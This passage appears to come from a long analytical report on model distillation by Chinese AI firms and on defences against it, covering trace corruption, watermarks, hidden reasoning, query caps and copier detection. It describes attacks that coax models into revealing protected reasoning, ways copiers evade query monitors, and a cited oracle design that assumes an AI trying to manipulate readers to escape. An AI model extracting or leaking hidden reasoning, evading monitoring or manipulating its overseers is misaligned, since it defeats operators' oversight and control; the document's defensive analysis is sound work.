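| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | Borderline |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't exactly match the name of any OpenAI model. The first may be GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, and the second is probably GPT-4.1 nano, from April 2025. At least nine of the twelve therefore came out too late to have helped train the original R1.

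The agencies may have meant later versions, because DeepSeek updated both models during 2025 and kept their names. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 could only have contributed to a version finished after late September, well outside the stated period. DeepSeek may still have distilled other models, but the agencies seem to have combined evidence from different periods, so the list is a poor guide to what went into any particular model.

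The dates also matter for the agencies' argument that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data acquired by distillation. The figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on the original V3. Only models available by December 2024 could have supplied data for that training run, and the list contains two or three of those.

The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose parameters OpenAI has published for anyone to download and use. Training on its outputs doesn't require unauthorised access, so its presence on the list is weak evidence of misconduct.

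The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it released in mid-July. Anthropic's report from the same month doesn't describe this. It says that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or the related Mythos models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is by Zhipu, which gave up because of the model's safeguards. The agencies may have had information that Anthropic lacked or chose not to publish, but there is little public evidence for this accusation.

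### Replies from China

Moonshot employee Randy Xian answered the accusation about Fable 5 by joking that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Xian's count leaves out Fable 5's first launch on 9 June, after which it was withdrawn until 1 July.

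Even five weeks would be very little time to build a model of K3's size from scratch, so it is very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 mainly on Fable 5's answers. Those answers could still have made a small contribution, because fine-tuning takes much less time than pre-training and a company could add new examples near the end. The dates don't show whether Moonshot used older Claude models, which were the main targets in Anthropic's report.

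Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, denied that K3 was a distilled copy of existing models and credited its performance to new technical designs. These include an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters in training) that Huang said gets as much from 20 trillion tokens of data as would be expected from 40 trillion. 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, also reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, while criticising Moonshot, conceded that distillation couldn't account for K3's performance. Huang's explanation is compatible with some distillation, because a company can improve a model's design and still train it on another model's answers.

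China's commerce ministry called the advisory groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson describes distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American ones, and says US companies have disclosed distilling many Chinese models. In a longer Chinese version, Xinhua's *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026), the spokesperson adds that Washington is tying the interests of individual companies to national security. The spokesperson also objects to the regional restrictions in US companies' user agreements.

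The charge of a double standard has some merit. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, a US company, used data generated by Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. But Moonshot publishes Kimi's parameters and allows such use, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI forbid competitors to train on their models' outputs. In its reply, the ministry defends distillation as a technique but does not address how the companies allegedly obtained access.

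A foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed China's progress in AI to self-reliance. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, points out that Mao didn't dispute any of the accusations against particular companies. As of 10 September, none of the companies was publicly known to have answered them in detail either, so most of the specific claims had no reply. The companies' silence isn't an admission, since they might have legal or political reasons for it.

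### How much the campaigns contributed

Several researchers accept that the campaigns took place but doubt that they explain much of the Chinese companies' progress. After Anthropic's first report, Interconnects estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected between 150 and 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. For comparison, the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open US model, had 20 billion. Interconnects wrote that this much data could meaningfully improve a model, but it did not consider distillation crucial to the companies' abilities. It expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect.

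The September figures weaken the part of this argument that rests on volume. On the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, at least 75 times as many as the Olmo set. But volume is a poor measure of how much a student model benefits. In the s1 experiment, a student trained on 59,000 examples did only slightly better than one trained on 1,000 well-chosen examples, and many of Alibaba's exchanges may have been near-repeats.

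Lambert, who also writes Interconnects, has since argued that distillation is becoming less important as companies put more effort into reinforcement learning. In Lambert's view, another model's answers are most useful for getting a student model started in a field that is new to it, such as the research-level physics problems on which US models have a large lead, and developers still have a lot of work to do themselves after that. If this is right, an oracle's answers could be especially valuable to imitators, because many of the fields it covers would be new to every other model.

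Beren argues that Chinese companies could hire human experts if they lost access to US models. US developers pay such experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning, which Beren regards as distillation from people. Chinese companies get similar data from US models because it is cheaper and easier, but China has plenty of experts. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, from the newsletter Interconnected, likewise predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback, mostly for independent companies that lack the large technology firms' own data.

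On this view, the companies' persistence shows that Claude's answers are a bargain, but not that they are irreplaceable. The argument seems sound for ordinary programming and mathematics, but Beren also thinks the hard parts of reinforcement learning are building varied practice tasks and scoring attempts reliably. Anthropic's later report suggests that Claude helped with this work. Alibaba used it to develop practice environments, Xiaomi used it to reconstruct programming environments from transcripts, and Zhipu had it write tasks, solutions and tests. The companies may therefore have gained more from Claude than answers to imitate.

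Companies with fewer chips stay close to their richer rivals, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that they are unlikely to do so by finding new ideas faster, since many of the most notable innovations have come from the organisations with the most computing power. Distillation could be part of the explanation, because each response gives the copier the benefit of computing someone else has already done. But companies can also keep up by adopting methods that others have published, and request counts don't show how much each contributed.

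To measure directly how much the collected answers contributed, someone would have to train the same model twice, once with them and once without. Only the accused companies could do this for their own models, and they have little reason to publish the result. Anthropic says its research found significant gains in programming, reasoning and agentic tasks from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It hasn't released figures for this claim or for its claim about hazardous subjects.

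According to Lambert, Chinese models sometimes produce answers that identify them as Claude because they were trained on its text. Such answers show that Claude's text was in the training data, but some of that text could have come from public web pages.

Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, tried a more systematic test. They trained one set of Llama models on a Qwen teacher's reasoning and another set only on reference answers, then measured how well each model predicted the teacher's reasoning. By comparing a suspect model with both sets, they detected every distilled model at a significance level of 2%. The suspect models had only 3 billion parameters, and the testers knew which teacher to look for. Repeating the test for K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would be far harder. Even a reliable test would show only whether distillation took place, and a student model can carry clear traces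 of its teacher's text without having gained much ability from it.

The accusers have commercial and political reasons to emphasise the gains. Chinese open models compete with theirs at much lower prices. Anthropic also supports limits on chip exports to China, and it argues that Chinese companies' rapid progress depends in significant part on what they have taken from US models. People who accept that argument would no longer see the progress as evidence that export controls have failed. Only Anthropic has the records needed to make the counts, and nobody outside the company has checked them, though its interests don't show that the counts are wrong. Some of the doubters have interests too. Beren's company also trains on other models' outputs, and Lambert works on open models.

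The dispute matters less for an oracle than for trade policy. Beren's argument depends on human experts being able to write answers about as good as Claude's. No expert could match the answers of an oracle far more capable than people, so a company cut off from the oracle couldn't buy equally good answers elsewhere. The oracle's answers would therefore be worth much more to a copier than Claude's are now, even if each one were harder to learn from.

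## Tests of answers made less useful for training

An operator could in principle change an oracle's answers in ways that no reader would mind but that would mislead a student model trained on thousands of them. This could work because the student learns from what the answers have in common, while a reader uses them one at a time. Researchers have altered reasoning traces this way with some success. This seems harder to do with a deliverable, which may have to be correct in every detail.

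### Antidistillation sampling

A language model usually has several reasonable words to choose from at each point in a text. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) shift that choice towards words that would harm a student model trained on them. The operator doesn't know which model a copier will train, so it uses a stand-in called a proxy student.

The operator chooses a task to protect, such as solving mathematics problems, and measures the proxy's loss on worked examples. The gradient of this loss, g, is the direction in which a small change to the proxy's parameters θ increases the loss fastest. Training the proxy on a word w would move its parameters in the direction ∇log p(w), which makes w more likely. The word is harmful if the dot product g · ∇log p(w) is positive, meaning that the two directions partly agree.

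Calculating a separate gradient for every word in the vocabulary would be far too slow. But the same dot product also measures how quickly w becomes more likely as the parameters move along g. The operator therefore saves two copies of the proxy, one moved a small distance along g and one moved equally far the other way, and compares their predictions:

Δ(w) = [log p(w; θ + εg) − log p(w; θ − εg)] / 2ε

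One run of each copy gives Δ for every possible next word. If Δ is positive, training on w would make the proxy worse at the task. The teacher then picks its next word with probability proportional to

exp(log p_T(w) / τ + λ · Δ(w))

where p_T is the teacher's own probability for the word, τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher is halfway through a calculation and has three possible next words. With invented values of Δ and a temperature of 1, its choices change as follows:

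| Next word | Δ | λ = 0 (no defence) | λ = 1 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | −0.5 | 50.0% | 25.7% | 1.1% |
| "then" | 0.5 | 45.0% | 62.8% | 54.3% |
| "minus" (a mistake) | 1.0 | 5.0% | 11.5% | 44.6% |

At λ = 1, the main effect is to replace one harmless word with another, but mistakes also become more common. At λ = 4, the teacher makes the mistake almost half the time.

In the main experiments, the teacher was DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student of R1, the proxy was a Qwen model and the real student was a Llama model, both with 3 billion parameters. The tests included GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects:

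| Test | Teacher without defence | Teacher with defence | Student of undefended teacher | Student of defended teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90% | 89% | 65% | 56% |
| MMLU | 72% | 68% | 52% | 40% |

Raising the temperature until the teacher lost the same amount of accuracy had almost no effect on the student. For MATH, a set of competition problems, Savani and colleagues show the trade-off only in a graph. They report that the student's accuracy again fell while the teacher lost relatively little.

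At a stronger setting on GSM8K, training on the traces left the student less accurate than it had been without any distillation, but the teacher's accuracy fell to 70%. At the milder setting in the table, the student probably still gained from the traces, but by less. Even that setting made the teacher get about one more question wrong in every hundred. A company that sells homework help might accept the extra errors, but the operator of an oracle that designs aircraft parts could not.

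The method worked even though the proxy and the student came from different model families. During training, the student's loss on the altered traces fell while its loss on held-out examples rose, so it was learning the wrong things from the traces. However, the two models were the same size and fairly similar in ability. An oracle's operator would have to choose a proxy today for students that other people might build several years later. The operator would also have to pay for the extra computation, which roughly doubled the cost of writing each answer in these experiments.

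### Rewriting the reasoning

In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) argue that antidistillation sampling reduces accuracy too much to be practical. They also found that at effective strengths it often produces unnatural or incoherent text. They object that DOGe, which retrains the teacher's final layer to make its text harmful to students, doesn't let the operator adjust the strength without retraining the layer. They say another method, which removes the model's remarks to itself and puts each intermediate conclusion before the reasoning for it, preserves the meaning better but has little effect on students.

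Ma and colleagues let the teacher write normally, then have a second language model rewrite the trace, with instructions to make it less useful for training while keeping the answer correct and the text coherent. A plainly worded instruction already worked well. To find a better one, they had another model propose several instructions, trained proxy students on traces rewritten under each, and scored the instructions by how much accuracy the proxies lost. They gave the model these scores before it proposed the next batch. They also tried choosing the changes with gradients, as Savani and colleagues had, but this took a lot of computation and harmed the students less.

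With the best instruction, students scored below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH, and their accuracy was up to 61.3% lower than that of students trained on the original traces. More capable students lost more accuracy, perhaps because they learned the corrupted reasoning more thoroughly. This is encouraging for an operator, since most of the obstacles to imitation discussed so far weaken as students improve.

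The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH because the rewriter, gpt-oss-120b, had about 17 times as many parameters as the teacher and corrected some of its mistakes. This way of helping readers while hindering students may not work for an oracle's answers, since no stronger model would be available to correct them. A weaker rewriter might introduce errors into reasoning too difficult for it, and neither the rewriter nor the customer would be likely to detect them.

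Ma and colleagues mainly judged usefulness by whether the final answer was right. That test is reasonable for people who want only the answer, and they don't need the reasoning trace at all. People who read an oracle's reasoning would mostly want to check it or learn from it, and text that misleads a student model might mislead them too.

### How a copier could respond

A copier who suspects tampering can try to clean the traces. Ma and colleagues ran their rewritten traces through Parrot, a paraphrasing program from 2021, before training students on them. The students did even worse, because paraphrasing destroyed more of the traces' structure. Giving extra weight to the most informative steps also increased the damage. The main experiments on antidistillation sampling don't include a copier who paraphrases or filters the text.

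These are fairly weak tests of whether the defenses would stop a determined copier. Parrot is much less capable than current language models, which could rewrite each trace from the question and answer instead of rewording it. Ma and colleagues also assume that the copier uses a single teacher and trains by imitation alone. Reinforcement learning may undo the harm to the copier's model, as the title of *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* states.

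A copier can also discard the traces and keep the answers. Both defences try to keep the final answer correct, so the copier can still use it as an answer key for reinforcement learning or reconstruct reasoning from it. If the student model is already close to solving the problems, damaged traces may therefore hinder the copier little more than missing ones would.

If an oracle provides only deliverables, its operator has no traces to damage and would have to change the deliverables themselves without making them wrong. How much they can be changed depends on the kind of deliverable. A program can run correctly with meaningless variable names and a tangled structure. A formal proof can be a long list of tiny steps that a computer can check but a person can hardly follow. An antibiotic's formula can't be changed this way, because a different formula is a different drug. Obscure programs are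 also hard to maintain and inspect, so customers who accepted them from a superhuman system would be less likely to find anything wrong with them.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

An operator may instead accept that people will train on the answers and try to prove it later. This requires a watermark, a pattern in the answers that a student model picks up during training. A fingerprint is a feature that identifies a particular model, for example when someone fine-tunes an openly released model in breach of its licence. It would help an oracle's operator recognise stolen parameters, but a student trained from scratch on the oracle's answers would not normally contain it.

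Ma and colleagues used their rewriting model to hide a message of the form "trigger = target" in 10% of the teacher's traces. A student trained on the traces learns to associate the trigger with the target. To test a suspect model, the operator gives it prompts containing the trigger and checks whether it responds with the target. The trigger is secret and has no effect on ordinary questions.

They compared this with several earlier watermarks. One replaces words with chosen synonyms, one makes the teacher favour a preselected set of tokens, and one inserts messages directly into the text. The table shows how often each test identified a student trained on marked text, and how often it wrongly accused a model that had not trained on the teacher's answers. The two figures in each cell are for tests with 5 and 20 questions:

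| Watermark | Teacher's accuracy | Detected, 8-billion student | False alarms | Detected, 3-billion student | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | – | – | – | – |
| Synonyms | 88.8% | 94% / 100% | 76% / 100% | 95% / 100% | 80% / 100% |
| Favoured tokens | 71.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 1% |
| Inserted messages | 88.8% | 77% / 100% | 0% / 2% | 27% / 52% | 0% / 0% |
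| Rewritten traces | 91.0% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 2% | 55% / 99% | 0% / 0% |

The synonym test flags almost every model as an imitator, since any model may happen to use the same words. The rewritten traces give by far the best combination of results, and Ma and colleagues describe their false-alarm rate as essentially zero. However, each figure comes from 100 trials, and zero false alarms in 100 trials is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. The trials also reused the same few innocent models with different prompts. An operator would want to try the test on many unrelated models before accusing a company on this evidence.

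The watermark survived three attempts to remove it. Deleting the three tokens on either side of every equals sign badly damaged the students, but the mark was still detectable. Paraphrasing made it easier to detect. A training method designed to remove statistical watermarks also failed, because this mark doesn't change how often the model uses particular words in ordinary text. But the copier in these tests knew nothing about the message. A copier who compared thousands of traces might notice the strange, recurring association, and could then delete it without harming the rest of the traces.

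A watermark would be harder to hide in an oracle's deliverables. It could go in a program's comments or variable names, or in a mechanical design's dimensions, using digits too small to affect how the part works. But a copier could remove it by renaming the variables or rounding the numbers. The operator might also need a watermark less, since a rival model that suddenly designed drugs as well as the only superhuman system would already arouse suspicion. That would not prove copying, because the rival might have acquired the skill independently.

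Even a perfect watermark doesn't prevent the transfer. Ma and colleagues design theirs to leave the student's accuracy intact, and the operator can test the student only after someone has trained it. If the student's makers have published its parameters by then, nobody can recall them. A watermark can deter companies that fear lawsuits or sanctions, but it gives little protection against groups beyond the law's reach. It also gives little protection against groups that keep their models private, because the operator must be able to query a model to test it.

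### Measured protection of hidden reasoning

Commercial developers have mainly tried to keep the original reasoning traces from leaving their systems. According to OpenAI, the attackers in the summer campaign it disrupted got its models to reveal protected reasoning by manipulating exchanges with them, without breaking encryption or getting into a database. An operator that withholds an oracle's reasoning would have to withstand the same kind of attack.

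In November, OpenAI published a measurement of how well its models resist this. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the average success rates for attacks by six AI models. The attacking models saw only what an outside customer would see and could change their approach in response to what happened:

| Reasoning the attacker wanted | GPT-6 Astra, original protections | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated protections |
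|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

A copier would use whichever request works better. For GPT-6 Astra that was the earlier request, at 54.0%, and for GPT-6.2 Astra it is the current one, at 0.9%, so the improvement against a copier is about 60-fold. The headline improvement of 270-fold is for the earlier request alone, which fell from 54.0% to 0.2%. Both the model and its protections changed between the two columns, so the figures don't show how much the protections achieved by themselves.

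If each success yields one complete trace, collecting 800,000 traces, as for DeepSeek's students, would take about 89 million attempts at a 0.9% success rate, or about a month at the peak rate of Alibaba's campaign. Collecting 1,000 traces, as in s1, would take about 111,000 attempts. A success rate below 1% therefore doesn't stop a large campaign by itself, but the copier needs more than a hundred attempts for each trace, which gives the operator many more chances to notice. Even when the average success rate is low, one attack may work nearly every time, and a copier who found it would use it repeatedly.

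OpenAI trains the model to decline requests for its reasoning, uses separate models to screen requests and responses for leaks, and ties stored reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If a customer edits an earlier part of the conversation, the system drops the reasoning that came after it. The model then has to redo that reasoning, which takes time, costs the customer money, and can make the answer worse. 日本時事新聞 points out that OpenAI gives no figure for how often it blocks legitimate requests.

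In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence, from real traffic rather than staged attacks, that new protections had cut the amount of data harvested by distillers by 90 to 99 percent. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so the reduction would look larger than it was if a new method escaped notice. According to 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, Anthropic's screening wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests. On a service with a million requests a day, that could still mean up to 1,000 wrongly blocked.

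Keeping full traces secret may hinder imitators only moderately if customers still receive summaries. In OpenAI's experiment, students trained on full traces scored 36.0% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, and those trained on summaries scored 26.2%. When the students had much less room to think, those trained on summaries did better, scoring 18.0% against 13.6%. 许 reports Anthropic's figures for SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, as 80.4% with full traces and 71.8% with summaries.

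An oracle's operator could go further and release no summaries. It could also delete the reasoning after each question so that an attacker could not extract it later, but customers' follow-up questions could then no longer build on it. An attacker could still ask the oracle to include its current reasoning in the answer, for example as comments in a program, and screening would have to distinguish this reasoning from the documentation that customers need.

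Hiding the reasoning also makes the system harder to supervise. O’Shei objects that customers need to see a model's reasoning because it often shows the first sign that an automated task is going wrong. An oracle's operator could read the hidden reasoning, but customers would then depend entirely on the operator to notice problems.

### Deliberately altered answers

The joint advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI recommends a more aggressive defence, in which companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillation so that the copier gains less from them. Secrecy helps because a copier whose request is refused can switch to another account at once, whereas one who receives altered answers may spend weeks training on them before noticing.

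The alterations might have to be substantial to do much damage, since the student in s1 improved greatly even though nearly half of its training answers were wrong. Errors would probably do more harm if a student had to learn something new from the answers. The advisory also says that Chinese companies copying models use sophisticated quality checks to detect defensive measures.

An oracle's purpose makes the recommendation much more dangerous. A copier who can check answers, such as formal proofs or programs with good tests, can discard the altered ones. Altered answers would mislead a copier mainly in fields where checking is slow or impossible, such as predicting how a drug will behave over twenty years, and an honest customer couldn't detect the alteration there either. An engineer might build a bridge from a design that the operator had weakened on purpose.

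Some honest customers would receive altered answers. Suppose an oracle answers a million questions a day, 1% of them from copiers, and the operator identifies 90% of the copiers' questions and wrongly suspects only 0.1% of the others, the upper limit that Anthropic reports for a different kind of screening. The operator would then alter 9,000 answers to copiers and 990 to honest customers, so about one altered answer in ten would go to an honest customer. These mistakes could be more serious than a commercial chatbot's, because a hospital could do irreversible harm by treating patients with the wrong compound.

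Altered answers could harm innocent people even when the operator suspects the right account. If Anthropic had altered the replies that Moonshot reportedly relayed to its own customers, the errors would have reached people who thought they were using Kimi.

Anthropic has tried a milder form of secret intervention, though not against suspected distillation. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model silently gave weaker answers to some requests related to developing advanced AI. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the only notice was in a 319-page safety document. Researchers objected, and within days Anthropic apologised and said it would tell users whenever a request went to its less capable Opus 4.8 model. Users would presumably object more strongly to deliberately wrong answers than to weaker ones.

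Under the revised policy, an operator could openly refuse suspected copiers or give them a weaker model's answers, labelled as such. Copiers would then know which of their accounts are suspected and could move to new ones sooner. But customers suspected by mistake could appeal or look for help elsewhere, and all other customers could continue to rely on the oracle's answers.

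## Limits on queries and access

An operator can leave an oracle's answers intact and still limit how many it releases and who receives them. Such a limit works only if the answers any one copier collects, by every route and over all the years of operation, amount to less than a student model needs. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, recommend that people who propose a defence state what they assume about the copier's query budget, data budget and way of interacting with the model. They found that whether antidistillation sampling counts as effective can depend on these assumptions, and they warn that vague assumptions create a false sense of security. A quota of fifty questions per customer is vague in this way because it leaves open how many customers work together and how much each answer contains.

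### What to count

Suppose a customer asks an oracle to prove a famous conjecture, and the oracle writes the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In this example, the proof could be 17 million lines long, or 76,000 in a more compact version.

An operator who counted queries would record one answer in either case. But many lines of a Lean proof can serve as separate training examples, with what has been proved so far as the question and the next step as the answer. The long version might supply millions of examples, more than the 800,000 samples that DeepSeek used to train R1's students. If we assume ten tokens per line and one bit of information per token, the long version contains 170 million bits and the short one 760,000. The true difference may be smaller, since much of the long version could be repetition.

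Other deliverables also contain many examples. A program with 300 functions contains 300 small tasks with their solutions. A customer could use a single query to request a catalogue of 10,000 turbine blades, one for each set of operating conditions.

An operator would do better to count information as well as queries. One way is to run a strong public model on each answer and add up −log₂ p over all the tokens, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. Tokens with a high probability add almost nothing, so the total roughly measures how much information the answer contains beyond public knowledge. The total would also include arbitrary details, such as variable names, and it wouldn't show which bits matter. For example, a new antibiotic's formula might come to a hundred bits and be worth more than a very long program.

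Some experimental evidence supports counting bits. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) reports that the number of queries an attack needed was inversely proportional to the information in each answer, though the attacks targeted hidden instructions and safety training and did not try to copy a skill.

A theorem in *OML* (2024), which proposes ways of distributing a model while its owner keeps control, shows how a cap depends on the copy the operator wants to prevent. The number of authorised answers N must satisfy

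N < c · (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where d measures the model's complexity, ε is the error allowed in the copy, δ is a probability of failure and c is a constant. Preventing a copy with 1% error allows a hundred times as many answers as preventing one with 10% error. A cap that rules out near-perfect copies may therefore release far more than a copier needs for a rough one, and a rough copy of a superhuman chemist could still be dangerous. Another theorem in the same work states that no scheme is perfectly secure against a copier with unlimited queries.

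### Quotas and pooled accounts

Suppose an operator allows each user 50 answers a day. One user would need almost 44 years to collect 800,000 answers, but a group of 1,000 users would need only 16 days. As with AlphaFold Server's daily quota, the limit restricts individuals but hardly affects a large group. It may not even restrict individuals enough, because one user could collect 1,000 examples, the size of s1's training set, in 20 days.

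The operator would have to limit each user to ten answers a year to keep 1,000 cooperating users from collecting more than 10,000. Honest users would have the same limit, and the copier could double its total by recruiting another 1,000 people.

The users in such a group can be fake. According to Anthropic, Chinese companies use proxy services that open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. These services also use access keys stolen from legitimate companies, so some of their requests count against those companies' quotas. Copiers can avoid quotas altogether by buying saved transcripts, as SenseTime reportedly did.

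Honest customers also reveal what they receive. A drug company has to disclose its compound to regulators and usually patents it, and a competitor can buy a turbine and measure the blades. Over time, a copier could gather thousands of an oracle's results from patents, scientific papers and products without opening an account.

The alternative is a cap on the total number of answers released to everyone. If the oracle gives only 5,000 answers, no combination of accounts, thefts and purchases can collect more than 5,000. To protect a particular skill, the operator would also need a cap for each subject, since otherwise customers could use all 5,000 answers on one, such as turbine blades. The total cap would have to cover the oracle's whole lifetime, because a limit of 5,000 a year would release 50,000 answers in a decade, and student models will probably need fewer examples by then.

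A cap on the total number of answers forces the operator to decide who gets them. A rich copier could buy a large share in an auction, or enter a lottery many times under false names. The operator would probably have to choose questions on their merits, which is slow and gives the operator a lot of power over who benefits from the oracle.

### Oracles that choose from a short list

An operator can also limit the length of each answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only pick from a list of answers that its operators consider safe. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice from a list of 1,024 compounds carries at most ten.

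Armstrong and O'Rourke designed this oracle to prevent manipulation. They assume that the oracle wants to escape and might trick its readers into releasing it, which it could hardly do with a bare "yes". They didn't consider imitators, but short answers also make imitation harder. The counting bound implies that a student that lacks 10,000 bits of the oracle's rule needs at least 1,000 ten-bit choices. Four programs of 3,000 tokens each, at one bit per token, would contain that many bits.

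An oracle can be imitated even if it has no reason to manipulate its readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, has no such reason because it earns its reward only on the rare occasions when nobody reads its answer. But the design sets no limit on how much the oracle can write, so a copier could learn from it as easily as from any other oracle.

Short answers can add up to a long message, as Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss. Suppose operators trust no message longer than five bits but want a choice among 1,024 items, which takes ten. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest, but each might then supply half of a harmful message. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose verifying the first half before asking for the second. Verification doesn't help against a copier, who wants correct answers. A customer could obtain a 300-bit formula by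 asking 300 yes-or-no questions about its atoms and bonds, and the operator would have released as much information as if it had given out the formula directly. Even at ten bits per answer, the 1,000 users with 50 answers a day would collect 182.5 million bits a year, so a low-bandwidth oracle also needs a cap on the total number of bits it releases.

A copier could also fill the list with designs from its own student. If the student produces 1,024 turbine blade designs and the oracle picks the best, the student can train on that one. Each choice still gives only ten bits of information, but that information is about designs the student is likely to produce.

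Restricting the oracle to a list of answers makes it much less useful because it can't offer anything that people haven't already thought of. A laboratory with 1,024 candidate antibiotics could find out which one to test first, which might save years of work. But if none of them is effective, the oracle can't supply one that is. Lists work better for decisions between known options. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of choosing a research project to fund. The funders support both the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, and they reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out.

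### Identity checks and bans

A provider can enforce a limit per customer only if it knows who its customers are. When Anthropic sees signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, it can require proof of identity, and it bans accounts that don't provide it. These checks make it harder to pool accounts, because a copier needs a real or convincingly faked person for each one. But they don't show what a real customer does with the answers.

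Bans have had mixed results. When Anthropic banned one of Alibaba's two main groups of accounts, which contained nearly 5,000, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the other. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can act against all of them together.

Bans have also become faster. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) quotes October figures from Anthropic, which reports banning tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of their joining a campaign, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. At the rate Alibaba's accounts reached when its campaign peaked, each account could complete about 70 exchanges in two hours, so collecting 800,000 would take about 11,000 accounts. That would be difficult but not impossible for a company that has already used thousands. Such bans would barely hinder a small campaign.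 If a copier used each account's full daily quota of 50 answers before it was banned, 20 accounts would supply 1,000 examples, which the operator couldn't take back.

### Detecting copiers from their questions

The operator can ban a copier quickly only if it can recognise one. This is hard because, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, people also use every known distillation method for harmless purposes. Some established detectors also examine one account at a time. According to *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), they are built on the assumption that an account is either entirely honest or contains a complete attack, so they aren't designed for a copier who spreads the questions across several accounts.

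*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested how well an operator could detect copying from the questions alone. The experiment added 50 copying accounts to records of real ChatGPT conversations, and each account asked about as many questions as an ordinary user. Detectors that judged accounts one by one caught almost nothing. When the copiers used questions from a public mathematics dataset, detectors that looked for groups of accounts with unusually similar interests caught the campaign in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. When half of the copiers' questions were ordinary ones, only one of the three main detectors still worked, and it caught the campaign in 50% to 96% of weeks.

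These results are probably too favourable for a large service. Copiers made up at least 14% of the accounts in each test, but 50 copiers' accounts on a service with 100,000 accounts would make up 0.05%. When the copiers' share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms low. A copier could also defeat the detectors by starting slowly, so that the detectors came to treat the campaign as normal traffic.

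Groups of honest users, such as students with the same homework or a company testing the model, could ask questions that look exactly like a campaign's. If such a group appears in a fraction π of weeks and the operator accepts false alarms in a fraction α of weeks, no detector can catch the campaign in more than α/π of weeks. With π = 10% and α = 1%, any detector will miss the campaign at least 90% of the time. Khilar thinks that campaigns that relay real customers' requests, as Moonshot reportedly did, may be impossible to detect from questions alone.

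Hiding from detectors can reduce what the copier learns. When a small student lacked mathematical skill, the campaigns that escaped every detector improved it at most 42% as much as an easily detected campaign did, because so many of their questions taught it nothing useful. But a student that already had the skill gained 9.8 points from 100 mathematics questions, gained no more from 900, and did just as well with disguised questions. Detection therefore offers the least protection when the oracle's answers only need to elicit an ability the student already has.

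#### Timing

Operators can also look at when requests arrive. In the study of dispatchers, Khilar gives the example of eight copies of a program that share 40 accounts. Each copy sends a question, waits for the answer and then moves to another account, so about eight accounts are busy at any time. The detector calculates

R = Var(N) / Σᵢ Var(Xᵢ)

where Xᵢ is the number of requests in progress on account i and N is the total. If 40 independent users were each busy a fifth of the time, every account would have a variance of 0.16. The variance of the total would be 40 × 0.16 = 6.4, so R would be 1. If exactly eight accounts were busy at every moment, the total would never change and R would be 0.

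Timing was most useful for finding the rest of a campaign once the operator had identified part of it. Starting from 20% of a campaign's accounts, the method took up to 20 minutes to rank the others. In tests on several types of campaign, among up to 3,069 real accounts, a campaign account ranked above a randomly chosen innocent one at least 92% of the time. An operator could still have many innocent accounts to check, because 8% of 3,000 is 240.

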